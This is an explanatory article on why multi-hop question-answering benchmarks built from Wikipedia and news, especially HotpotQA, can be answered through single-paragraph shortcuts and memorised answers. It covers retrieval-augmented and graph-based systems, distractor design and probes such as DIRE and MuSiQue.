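# Why question-answering benchmarks built on Wikipedia and news fail to test multi-hop reasoning in retrieval-augmented systems

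## What a multi-hop benchmark is supposed to show

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a corpus, the collection of documents the system may search, and a language model uses them to answer a question. A multi-hop benchmark tests such systems on a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. Each question should take two or more linked facts to answer, so that a high score shows that a system can combine information as well as find it. Most of the well-known benchmarks draw their text from Wikipedia or news articles.

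Critics now doubt that a high score on these benchmarks shows multi-hop reasoning. Their argument depends on how the systems retrieve text and how people wrote the questions.

### One question, two kinds of search

A language model's knowledge is fixed once training ends, so the model alone cannot answer questions about a company's private files or this morning's news. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to give a model knowledge from outside its training.

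The basic design, plain RAG, dates from 2020. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. An encoder (a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, its embedding) processed every chunk in advance. When a question came in, a second encoder embedded that too, and the system ranked the chunks by how well the two lists of numbers matched:

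$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

In this formula, x is the question, z is a chunk, and **q** and **d** are their embeddings. The more closely the embeddings match, the more likely the system is to pick the chunk. The system then gives the question and the few best-matching chunks (five or ten during training) to a language model, which writes the answer.

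An example in *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a multi-hop question can go wrong. The question, from the multi-hop benchmark MuSiQue, is in which district Alhandra, a retired Portuguese footballer, was born. One passage gives his birthplace as Vila Franca de Xira, Lisbon. A second passage describes the town as a municipality in the Lisbon District. The answer, Lisbon, already appears in the first passage.

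Plain RAG would probably find the footballer's passage, which contains his name. The town's passage is harder to find, because it never mentions him and has little in common with the question beyond the word "district", which many other passages also contain. The benchmark's irrelevant passages for this question include one about an Indian neighbourhood in Kannur District and one about a house in a historic district in Wisconsin. The system scores each chunk against the question alone, so naming the town in the footballer's passage doesn't raise the score of the town's own passage. Some newer systems embed a whole document before dividing it into chunks, which gives each chunk some context, but only from its own document.

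(A careful reader may have noticed that the footballer's passage already contains the word "Lisbon". A system that guessed from this passage alone would get full marks.)

Graph-based RAG does more processing before any question arrives. In HippoRAG, built by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, a language model extracts triples from each passage in the corpus. A triple is a fact in the form of subject, relation and object. The footballer's passage yields (Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira), and the town's passage yields (Vila Franca de Xira, is a municipality in, Lisbon District). The two triples share an entity, so they form a graph with a path from the footballer to the district. The system also links names that are similar but not identical, such as two spellings of one place.

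At question time the language model picks out the named entity, "Alhandra", and the system finds the matching node in the graph. It then runs an algorithm called Personalized PageRank, which models a walker who starts at Alhandra and at each step has a one-in-two chance of jumping back to the start; otherwise the walker follows a random edge. Nodes that the walker visits often get a high probability. To score a passage, the system multiplies each phrase's probability by the number of times the phrase occurs in the passage, and adds up the results. Vila Franca de Xira is one step from Alhandra, so its passage now ranks second, behind the footballer's. The next three passages are about Portugal, the Huguenots and East Timor, apparently because they all contain the word "Portuguese", so the ranking is still noisy. As in plain RAG, the top passages then go to a language model, which writes the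 answer.

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh et al., 2024) presents Microsoft's GraphRAG, another graph-based system, but one built for a different sort of question. It handles questions like "what are the main themes in this dataset?", where no handful of chunks contains the answer. GraphRAG also starts by extracting entities and relationships. It then divides the graph into nested communities of closely related entities and has a language model summarise each one, using the summaries of smaller communities to summarise larger ones. To answer a question, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries, rates how helpful each draft is, and merges the useful ones.

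A system can also get from the footballer to the district without a graph, by searching more than once. It reads the first passage, finds the name of the town, and searches for that. Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines, in which a designer fixes the order of the steps, from agents, in which the model chooses at run time what to retrieve and how often. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report that a single HippoRAG search does about as well as one repeated-search method, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the retrieval cost. They also describe questions on which repeated search struggles, such as finding a Stanford professor who works on Alzheimer's disease when no passage mentions both facts. There may be thousands of Stanford professors and thousands of Alzheimer's researchers, and the question doesn't indicate which to look up first.

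According to Tang and colleagues, structure helps only when the reasoning a task requires follows that structure and the structure provides something similarity search cannot. A benchmark meant to show the value of a graph therefore needs questions that meet both conditions.

### Hops, bridges and distractors

A hop is one step from a known fact to the next fact needed for the answer. The Alhandra question has two hops, from the man to his birthplace and from the birthplace to its district. It is also a bridge question, meaning the first fact supplies the entity to look up next. Vila Franca de Xira is the bridge entity.

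A comparison question, by contrast, names both entities. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" requires two facts and a comparison, but a system can look up the two players in either order or at the same time.

Supporting facts are the sentences or passages that a benchmark's creators mark as necessary for the answer. Distractors are irrelevant passages, like the one about the house in Wisconsin, that the creators add to the supporting ones to make the task harder.

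### Building HotpotQA

The Jordan and Bryant question comes from HotpotQA, a benchmark that all the critics discussed below single out. In *HOTPOTQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) set out to collect natural-language questions that require reasoning over more than one document. Earlier multi-hop datasets had relied on databases of facts, which limited the kinds of question they could contain. Yang and colleagues instead hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the questions.

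HotpotQA found in pilot studies that crowd workers could not write sensible multi-hop questions from most arbitrary sets of paragraphs. It therefore used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find paragraphs with something in common. It extracted every link from the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article and treated the linked article as the potential bridge. For example, to answer when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke and then find his birthday.

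Some links were unsuitable because they led to articles about countries, which are linked from many pages and often have little to do with them, or to technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol, which were too difficult for the crowd workers. So the team allowed only bridge entities from a set of pages they picked by hand, with the help of Wikipedia's lists of popular pages. For comparison questions, they compiled 42 lists of similar things, such as the world's highest mountains, and drew two entries from the same list. About three quarters of the pairs were for bridge questions and the rest for comparisons. For each pair, a worker read both paragraphs, wrote a question meant to require both, and marked the supporting sentences.

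Yang and colleagues watched for questions that needed only one paragraph. They call "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" a poor comparison question because anyone with the Iron Maiden article can answer it. Asking whether the two bands come from the same country avoids the problem. They also checked samples from the workers who wrote the most questions. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions into an "easy" training set.

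The resulting dataset has 112,779 questions, of which 18,089 form the easy set. A model of the time could answer another 56,814 with high confidence, and both groups went into the training data. The development and test sets, with 7,405 questions each, come from the remaining questions, so they were hard by the standards of 2018.

The test has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system gets the two paragraphs that the worker saw and eight distractors, which the team found by using the question as a search query. In the full-wiki setting, the system must instead search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, of which there are more than five million.

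The full-wiki setting was much harder for Yang and colleagues' baseline model, whose F1 fell from 59.0 in the distractor setting to 34.4. F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100, and crowd workers reached 91.4. On the development questions, nearly all of the drop came from bridge questions, where F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4. On comparison questions it fell only from 55.1 to 50.7. Yang and colleagues attribute this to retrieval, because a comparison question usually names both entities, whereas a bridge question leaves one for the system to find.

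They also read 100 of the development and test questions and sorted them by the reasoning that each one takes.

| Reasoning required | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain through a bridge entity | 42% | Which team does the most valuable player of a 2015 college basketball tournament play for? |
| Comparison of two entities | 27% | Did two particular rock bands have the same number of members? |
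| Finding the one entity that fits several descriptions | 15% | Which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra"? |
| Inferring a property through a bridge entity | 6% | In which city is a Marine unit, given the air station where it is based? |
| More than two supporting facts | 2% | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave a Japanese camera retailer its name? |
| One paragraph is enough | 6% | |
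| Unanswerable | 2% | |

By this count, just under half of the questions involve a bridge entity. A sample of 100 is small, so the 42% could easily be off by ten points in either direction. Later work has cast more doubt on the 6% figure for questions that need only one paragraph. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, for instance, include HotpotQA in their experiments only "for completeness", because other researchers had found it a much weaker test of multi-hop reasoning than its makers intended.

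### From a score to an ability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or trait it claims to measure. Psychologists have long used the term because they cannot observe a trait like personality directly, so they need some reason to believe that a questionnaire measures it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks for language models, where the question is how far a score supports a claim about an ability.

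One of their examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of how well a model does grade-school maths. Its makers also say the problems require "logical reasoning", but a claim about logical reasoning in general needs further argument. A model could be good at the arithmetic and reading comprehension in these problems without being good at logic elsewhere. It might also have seen very similar problems in training.

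This further argument is often missing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

HotpotQA is meant to test multi-hop reasoning by asking questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and it mainly scores systems on how well their answers match the correct ones. A correct answer gets the same credit whether the system reached it in two steps, guessed it or remembered it. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by also scoring systems on whether they picked out the right supporting sentences. Their baseline's combined score was only 41.4 in the distractor setting.

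### The argument against Wikipedia and news benchmarks

The current criticism comes largely from people who study graph-based RAG. Several comparisons had found that graph-based systems often do worse than plain RAG, which could mean either that graphs add little or that the tests don't require them. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests are a large part of the problem, and *GraphRAG-Bench* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes an overlapping case. Each team built its own replacement benchmark, and both benchmarks are called GraphRAG-Bench.

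Their argument has four premises:

1. Questions that go by the name of multi-hop reduce to fetching a few separate facts. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a question about who founded the company Kjaer Weis and in which city that person was born. A system has to find a name and a birthplace, and then it is done. They contrast this with explaining why Kjaer Weis failed in a particular market (a hypothetical case), which would mean fitting financial reports, competitors' behaviour, consumer trends and regulatory changes into one account. In their terms, existing benchmarks test the difficulty of retrieval and neglect the difficulty of reasoning. Edge and colleagues had already described HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark of news articles, as tests of explicit fact retrieval.

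2. Wikipedia and news corpora are sparse and loosely linked. A system that works by following relations between entities needs relations to follow. According to Xiang and colleagues, generic text of this kind contains few explicit logical connections, and the graphs that one can extract from it fall far below what multi-hop reasoning requires.

3. These corpora lack explicit hierarchies. In a clinical guideline, symptoms point to a diagnosis and the diagnosis to a set of treatments, so a system can move between levels as well as from one fact to its neighbour. Xiang and colleagues hold that collections of encyclopedia and news articles have no such order to exploit. They are not satisfied with textbooks either, at least as an earlier benchmark called UltraDomain used them.

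4. The models have probably met the material in training. Xiao and colleagues press this point against HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a third Wikipedia-based set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions they consider likely to be covered in training data. A typical one asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah. Xiang and colleagues touch on the matter only when they describe their own benchmark, for which they chose lesser-known novels from before the twentieth century to limit the overlap with what models were trained on.

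The conclusion is that scores on such benchmarks cannot show whether a system reasons over several hops.

The wider conclusion, about multi-hop reasoning in any system, rests mostly on the claims about separate facts and remembered answers. If a question needs only separate facts, or if the model remembers the answer, a system can score well without any multi-hop reasoning. Sparse and flat corpora could leave a graph-based system with no advantage over plain RAG, even if it is very good at following connections, because the text contains so few. That would make the benchmark a poor way to compare the two kinds of system, which is what Xiang and colleagues mainly care about. But a question about two facts from a thinly connected corpus can still require a system to use the first fact to find the second.

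## Questions that look multi-hop but need only one passage

A question can have two parts without needing two facts to answer. How many facts it needs depends on its wording and on what else the reader has to choose from, since someone who sees only one possible answer has no reason to work through both parts. The crowd workers who wrote HotpotQA's questions saw the two supporting paragraphs but not the eight distractors, so they could not check whether a question needed two facts.

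Three groups of researchers tested whether questions written to be multi-hop require multi-hop reasoning. Chen and Durrett (2019) found that models unable to combine sentences could still answer many HotpotQA questions. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found much the same and worked out why. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied one shortcut that matters more for retrieval systems than the others do.

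### The bonobo question

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. A system is meant to find the animal, the bonobo, in a paragraph about the reserve, and then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in a separate paragraph about bonobos.

The eight distractors cover a quarry reserve in northern France, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, and parks and islands in the French Caribbean. None of them is about an animal. Min and colleagues point out that a reader can therefore skip the Lomako paragraph and find the answer in the only paragraph about an animal.

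The distractors are all places because they came from a search on the question's own words. The most distinctive of those words are the French name of a nature reserve, so the search returned other nature reserves. It was unlikely to return other animals, because the question doesn't name one. In many other bridge questions, too, the distractors probably resemble the first supporting paragraph but not the second, which contains the answer.

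### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built a model that, by design, could not combine information from different paragraphs. It used BERT, a language model from 2018, to process the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the candidate answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

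This model scored 67.08 F1 in the distractor setting. The best system on the March 2019 leaderboard that Min and colleagues reproduce scored 69.76. Some of the model's nine-point lead over HotpotQA's original baseline must come from BERT, a stronger reading model than earlier ones. But another team's system, which combined BERT with a graph network designed to link paragraphs, scored only 68.49, so linking paragraphs added very little on this test.

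People could also manage with one supporting paragraph. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 F1. A different group saw all but the supporting paragraph that leads to the one containing the answer, and scored 82.06. Some of them may have already known the answer or guessed correctly between two or three candidates, and the study had no group without paragraphs to show how often that happened. The students with all ten paragraphs may well have followed the intended chain, even though they didn't need to.

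### Why one paragraph was enough

Min and colleagues then read 100 bridge questions along with their paragraphs and sorted them by what made a single step sufficient.

| Type | Share | Example | Why one paragraph does or doesn't suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? | It doesn't: the distractors include several universities |
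| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | Only one paragraph describes an actress with a government position |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | The company had one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary |
| Single-hop by nature | 8% | When did Poison release "Shut Up, Make Love"? | One sentence contains everything |

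They set aside the remaining 4% because the benchmark's answers were wrong or ambiguous. With a sample of 100, the larger shares could each be off by nine or ten points, but a benchmark made up mostly of real multi-hop questions would be very unlikely to produce these results.

The bonobo question is one of those with weak distractors. A model can find the answer from the type of thing it must be, so this is often called an entity-type shortcut. To test how far the shortcut goes, Min and colleagues cut every question down to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question would become "What is the former name", with no mention of a reserve or an animal. The single-paragraph model still scored 52.13 F1 on the shortened questions, more than three quarters of its original score.

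Better distractors can't make a question multi-hop when its evidence is redundant. For example, Kaiser Ventures has only one founder, so a question about who founded it has the same answer regardless of which other paragraphs are included.

Comparison questions test multi-hop reasoning better than bridge questions do. Using a set of rules, Min and colleagues classed 45% of comparison questions, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, as always needing both paragraphs. Another 36% sometimes need both. For example, if the question is whether two things are both magazines and the first one isn't, there is no need to look up the second. The single-paragraph model scored about 55 F1 on both types, which is near chance because most of these questions have only two possible answers. It scored 70.54 on the 17% that need just one paragraph. The problem is therefore mainly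 with bridge questions, which make up about four fifths of the development set and are supposed to test chaining.

### Harder distractors

If weak distractors are the problem, stronger ones might fix it. For each question, Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched its words, ran their model on them, and kept as distractors the eight that the model ranked most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than a tenth of the new distractors were the same as the old ones. The model's score dropped from 67.08 to 46.84.

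Some drop was inevitable, since the distractors were paragraphs that had fooled this same model. After retraining on distractors chosen in the same way, the model recovered to 60.10. A second set of distractors, which also matched the supporting paragraphs in type (people with people, for example), lowered the original model's score further, to 40.73, but retraining raised it to 58.42. The retrained model still couldn't combine paragraphs, so it must have found other ways to tell the right paragraph from the distractors.

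Min and colleagues conclude that finding a small set of distractors that forces multi-hop reasoning was still an open problem. They suspect the search method was at fault. All 50 candidates came from a search on the question's words, which is how the bonobo question got passages about nature reserves as distractors.

### Matching words

Jiang and Bansal found a cruder shortcut, matching words in the question to words near the answer, in 26 of 50 bridge questions they sampled. One of their examples asks what the IFFHS, an organisation that compiles football statistics, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The answer is the World's Best Goalkeeper. A reader is supposed to find out first that the father is Peter Schmeichel. But matching words is enough, because "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" all appear next to the answer and no distractor mentions anyone else winning such a vote.

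Researchers added fake documents to test whether models used both supporting paragraphs. They copied the paragraph containing the answer, changed the answer to something similar (World's Best Defender) and replaced the titles that linked it to the other supporting paragraph. The fake still matched the question's words but was about somebody or something else, so the original answer remained the only correct one. A model close to the best of its time gave exactly the right answer to 42.32% of the ordinary questions, but only 26.67% when four fakes were added. When the fakes turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from a fake 96.3% of the time. Training on such fakes raised the score on questions with fakes to 37.65%.

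This is good evidence that the model relied on matching words, but weaker evidence about multi-hop reasoning, because Jiang and Bansal's two-step model also lost 13 points on the same fakes, while the ordinary model lost nearly 16.

They also advised people writing multi-hop questions not to make the last part too specific, or it will match the text around the answer. Their good example asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer, since "what government position" offers little to match. Min and colleagues use the same question to illustrate weak distractors. Both are right, because a specific ending lets a reader match words, while a vague one relies on the other paragraphs to supply competing answers, and in HotpotQA's distractor setting they often don't.

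Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, later counted the word-matching shortcut automatically. They took the five words on either side of the answer and dropped common words such as "the". A question had the shortcut if it contained at least two of the remaining words and at least 65% of them. This was true of 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) in an annotated subset of HotpotQA, compared with 56 of 5,791 (about 1%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions were generated from templates.

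The 21% is well below Jiang and Bansal's 52%. Their sample was small, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The automatic rule checks only for exact word matches close to the answer, and Ho and colleagues chose its thresholds using just 40 questions, so it probably misses cases a person would catch.

2WikiMultiHopQA still has shortcuts despite the 1% figure. Ho and colleagues noticed that its answers are often in the first sentence of a paragraph. When they added one unrelated sentence to each paragraph, a model trained only to give answers lost 13% of its exact-match score, compared with 3% on the HotpotQA subset. They also write that no existing dataset prevents the entity-type shortcut.

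### Searching all of Wikipedia

All of these tests gave the reader about ten paragraphs. A retrieval system usually has far more text to search, and some shortcuts carry over to that setting better than others.

The entity-type shortcut should weaken the most, because Wikipedia covers many animals that have had other names. The question also doesn't name the bonobo, so, as with Alhandra's birthplace, a single search will probably miss the second paragraph, as Min and colleagues' search did.

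The redundant-evidence shortcut works just as well in retrieval, since a search for "Kaiser Ventures founder" works in a corpus of any size. Word matching also still works, and it especially suits plain RAG because the words that give away the Schmeichel answer would also make a similarity search rank Peter Schmeichel's paragraph highly. A plain RAG system could find that paragraph in one search without establishing who Kasper's father is.

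Min and colleagues did run their single-paragraph model in the full-wiki setting, where it scored only about 38 F1. That might seem to show that the questions become properly multi-hop once the corpus is large. But a model can also fail because the search never gave it the right paragraph, and they ran a further test that helps to separate the two causes:

- With the usual ten paragraphs, including both supporting ones, the model scored 67.08.
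- With 500 paragraphs from a Wikipedia search, plus both supporting ones, it scored 53.12.
- With the 500 paragraphs alone, it scored 39.12.

Of the 28-point fall, about 14 points came from giving the model many more paragraphs to choose from, and another 14 from the search missing the supporting paragraphs. Min and colleagues mostly blame the search, which ranked paragraphs by the words they shared with the question. The shortcuts might score below 53.12 against the whole of Wikipedia, because a search of this kind fills the 500 retrieved paragraphs with ones like the first supporting paragraph, as it did with the nature reserves.

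The full-wiki setting also separated systems better. The top system on its leaderboard, Cognitive Graph, beat the single-paragraph model by more than ten points, while the best system in the distractor setting beat that model by less than three.

With ten paragraphs to search, 69% of HotpotQA's bridge questions and 17% of its comparison questions need only one paragraph. Together, these make up roughly 58% of the development set. If every weak-distractor question became multi-hop in a larger corpus, that share would fall to about 30%. This is still five times the 6% that Yang and colleagues originally reported, but most of HotpotQA would then require more than one paragraph.

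### How 35 and 26 became 61

People who cite the study tend to leave out these conditions. Roig's *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025), which introduces the RIKER benchmark, reports that single-hop reasoning can answer nearly 61% of HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. Min and colleagues don't give that total, which appears to be the sum of their 35% for weak distractors and their 26% for redundant evidence.

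The sum is correct for the 100 bridge questions they read, each with its ten paragraphs. It doesn't cover comparison questions, and over half of it comes from distractors that a system searching Wikipedia would never be limited to. Since Roig is writing about evaluating retrieval systems, the 26% is more relevant, or 34% counting the inherently single-hop questions.

*GRASP* (2026), which presents a search agent for multi-hop questions, similarly cites Min and colleagues for "pervasive reasoning shortcuts" in HotpotQA and doesn't mention the setting. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) and *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) make the opposite mistake. Both include HotpotQA among benchmarks whose questions can't be answered from any single retrieved passage. Researchers have known since 2019 that this is false for the Kaiser Ventures question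 and others like it.

The importance of the ten-paragraph condition also depends on how researchers now use the benchmark, which varies a lot. *StratRAG* (Patodiya, 2026) builds a new test for retrieval systems from HotpotQA's distractor setting, with 15 candidate documents per question, and the weak-distractor problem could easily remain there. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent for the open-domain setting that uses the bridge entity from its first search to write the second, so it at least attempts the intended route.

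*SupportChain* (2026) falls in between, with 1,000 HotpotQA questions and a shared corpus of 9,811 passages, about as many as pooling ten paragraphs per question would give. A pool like this would contain some paragraphs about other animals that could be mistaken for the bonobo paragraph, though far fewer than Wikipedia as a whole. Nobody seems to have repeated Min and colleagues' sorting of questions for a corpus of this size, so the share with weak distractors could be anywhere between zero and 35%.

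*NeuroPath* (2025), a retrieval method that builds up paths one hop at a time, found the supporting passages in HotpotQA better than HippoRAG 2 did, yet HippoRAG 2 led to better answers. The paper's explanation is that systems can guess answers in this benchmark, and it adds that plain RAG can often handle the questions. This explanation favors the paper's own method, which came second on answers, but the result is still some indirect evidence that many questions don't need both passages.

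### Do current language models take the same shortcuts?

The 2019 models were trained on tens of thousands of HotpotQA questions, so they could have learned the dataset's quirks. A general-purpose language model usually answers from a prompt with a few examples, so it might not learn them.

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, repeated the fake-document test on three open models. Jiang and Bansal's fakes had no effect. Llama-2-70B, for instance, went from 53.9 to 54.6 F1. The models no longer seem to rely on simple word matching, but they still use other shortcuts. Llama-2-13B scored 44.2 F1 on questions with the bridging paragraph removed, compared with 68.7 on ordinary ones.

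A harder set of fake paragraphs forms a complete false chain. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The true chain leads through the game Spy Hunter to Adam Dawes. The fake paragraphs describe a 1983 game by Atari and name the person who remade it in 2003, and GPT-4 gave that person as the answer. Four such paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 by 14 points and GPT-3.5's by 35. This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 lacks multi-hop reasoning, because GPT-4 seems to have followed a two-step chain and overlooked that the game came from the wrong company.

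Newer models are much harder to fool in this way. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 300 questions with false chains, and the models averaged 87.8% correct. They averaged 81.2% on a separate sample of 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions. The samples contain different questions, so the higher score doesn't mean that false chains help, but they can't be doing much harm.

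Tao and colleagues' main test is the closest modern equivalent of the experiment with the graduate students. They deleted the supporting sentences from one of the two paragraphs and asked the question again. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 69.7%. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text made no difference. When a model had first answered a question correctly, the deletion made its answer wrong only 16.6% of the time.

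This result differs from the 2019 one because Min and colleagues always left the paragraph with the answer in place, while Tao and colleagues deleted each support in turn, including the one that states the answer. Even if every spoiled answer came from deleting that support, only about a third of those deletions would have spoiled anything, and the models would still have answered correctly after the other two thirds. Some of these correct answers will be lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or answers that also appeared elsewhere in the text. Many probably come from memory, a problem that no choice of distractors can fix. The results on 2WikiMultiHopQA also suggest memory, because deletions there spoiled only 17.0% of answers even though its questions hardly ever have the word-matching shortcut.

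Weak distractors still seem to matter. On the questions with false chains, the same kind of deletion spoiled 48.9% of answers, about three times as many. The models depend more on each supporting fact when the text also offers a complete rival answer.

A benchmark can rule out memory altogether only if its facts are new. *NeoQA* (2025) tests models on invented news events, with multiple-choice answers that include "unanswerable". When the evidence for the bridge entity was missing, "unanswerable" was the correct choice. Models that got these questions wrong mostly picked the answer that would have been right with the full evidence. They can't have remembered it, so they must have worked it out from the remaining evidence and the options. A short list of options probably makes this easier, much as a question about an animal is easier when only one of ten paragraphs describes an animal.

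## Testing whether a system combined its facts

Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model did well on HotpotQA without combining facts. But most systems see all ten paragraphs at once, and the experiment couldn't show how many of their correct answers came from shortcuts rather than from combining facts. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that estimates this for any model.

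### Withholding part of the evidence

The proper way to combine facts varies from question to question, so Trivedi and colleagues check only a minimum requirement, that a system uses at least one supporting fact to select or interpret another. They call reasoning that fails this requirement disconnected.

One example is the question of which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A model is meant to find the year first and then the country that became independent in that year. However, the text mentions only one country becoming independent, so a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began.

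To catch this, a researcher withholds each fact in turn:

1. Remove the Cold War fact and ask the question. The model finds the only mention of a country becoming independent and confidently answers "India".
2. Restore the Cold War fact, remove the India fact and ask again. The model can find the start of the Cold War but no newly independent country, so its answer is a guess and its confidence should be low.
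3. Keep whichever answer the model was more confident in. This is "India", the correct answer.

The model never received the two facts in the same run, so it can't have used one to find the other. Asking it to list its evidence wouldn't reveal that either, because it can pick out the India fact in one run and the Cold War fact in the other, and pooling the two gives the complete list.

In general, let Q be the question, C the full text, F the set of supporting facts and M the model. M's reasoning on the question is disconnected if there is some way to split F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂, so that

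$$M(Q,\, C \setminus F_1) \;\oplus\; M(Q,\, C \setminus F_2) \;=\; \text{the correct output}$$

Here C \ F₁ is the text without the facts in F₁, and ⊕ combines the two outputs without reasoning about the question. It keeps the more confident answer and merges the lists of supporting facts.

A set of n facts can be split into two non-empty parts in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways. Each fact can go into either part, which gives 2^n arrangements. Two of these leave one part empty, and the rest count each split twice. Two facts therefore have one split, three facts have three, and four facts have seven.

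The researcher has to test every split of the facts, because a model may connect some facts and not others. Suppose it connects the first two of three facts but finds the third independently. It would fail on the two splits that separate the first two facts, and so appear to be reasoning properly. Only the split that isolates the third fact shows that the model didn't connect all three, because the model succeeds on it. So if a model succeeds on any split, its reasoning counts as disconnected.

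### How much XLNet combined

Trivedi and colleagues ran this probe on HotpotQA's distractor setting, treating each supporting paragraph as one fact. They tested XLNet, a language model from 2019, and their own version of HotpotQA's original baseline. For each question, they took the lower of the model's ordinary score and its score on the probe, so a lucky answer on the probe didn't count if the model normally got the question wrong. They attributed the rest of the ordinary score to combining facts.

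By this measure, only 17.5 of XLNet's 71.9 F1 points came from combining facts. The much simpler baseline scored 60.2 and got about as many points from combining facts. On a stricter score, which also required the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from combining facts. Most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA therefore came from better disconnected reasoning.

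The models had never been trained on texts with a supporting fact missing, which might have distorted their scores on the probe. To check this, the team repeated the probe after training the models on 1% and then 5% of its questions, and the results hardly changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't combine facts from different paragraphs. It scored 67.4 F1 on the ordinary questions and, as expected, almost the same on the probe.

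The 17.5 could still be too low. A model that can find "India" without the Cold War fact may use that fact anyway when it is available, much as Min and colleagues' graduate students may have followed the intended chain without needing to. The probe is a better measure of how much of a score is evidence of multi-hop reasoning than of how much such reasoning took place, but the evidence matters more for judging a benchmark.

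### Noticing that a fact is missing

A model that doesn't connect its facts is unlikely to detect that one of them is missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this to build a harder test, which they call contrastive support sufficiency. They made three versions of each HotpotQA question, one with both supporting paragraphs and two with one of them missing. They also removed a distractor paragraph from the complete version so that its length wouldn't give it away. The model has to judge whether each version contains enough information, and answer the question when it does. If it misjudges any of the three, it scores zero for the whole group, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero.

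In the Cold War example, the text also mentions a war that began in 1950. If the text lacks the Cold War fact, a model that looks for its two facts separately will probably use this other war and classify the text as sufficient. A model that connects the facts will detect that 1950 doesn't match the year of India's independence.

The team trained XLNet on the probe itself to measure how well disconnected reasoning could score on each test. It reached 59.8 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA and 40.7 on the version with sufficiency judgements. The sufficiency judgements make shortcuts less useful, but 40.7 is still high for a method that never connects two facts. Jiang and Bansal's fake documents reduced shortcuts less. On a combined score for answers and supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning reached 47 F1 with the fake documents, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with both.

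Trivedi and colleagues ran two checks because stricter marking could lower scores without testing reasoning any better. In the first, XLNet had to correctly answer three copies of each question that differed only in which distractor was missing, and its score barely fell. In the second, crowd workers looked at 115 questions and found only two in which a distractor could replace a supporting paragraph. From this the team estimated that people would lose about 6 points of exact match on the new test, compared with about 18 for the models.

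### Building questions from the bottom up

The sufficiency test repairs existing questions. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) instead tried to write questions that required connected reasoning from the start. They kept Wikipedia as the source.

One HotpotQA question they criticise asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader should first have to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, but can skip that step because the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel. A second question, which they offer as a contrast, asks only which novel an author was best known for. Its paragraphs mention three such novels, so the reader has to identify the author to choose the right one.

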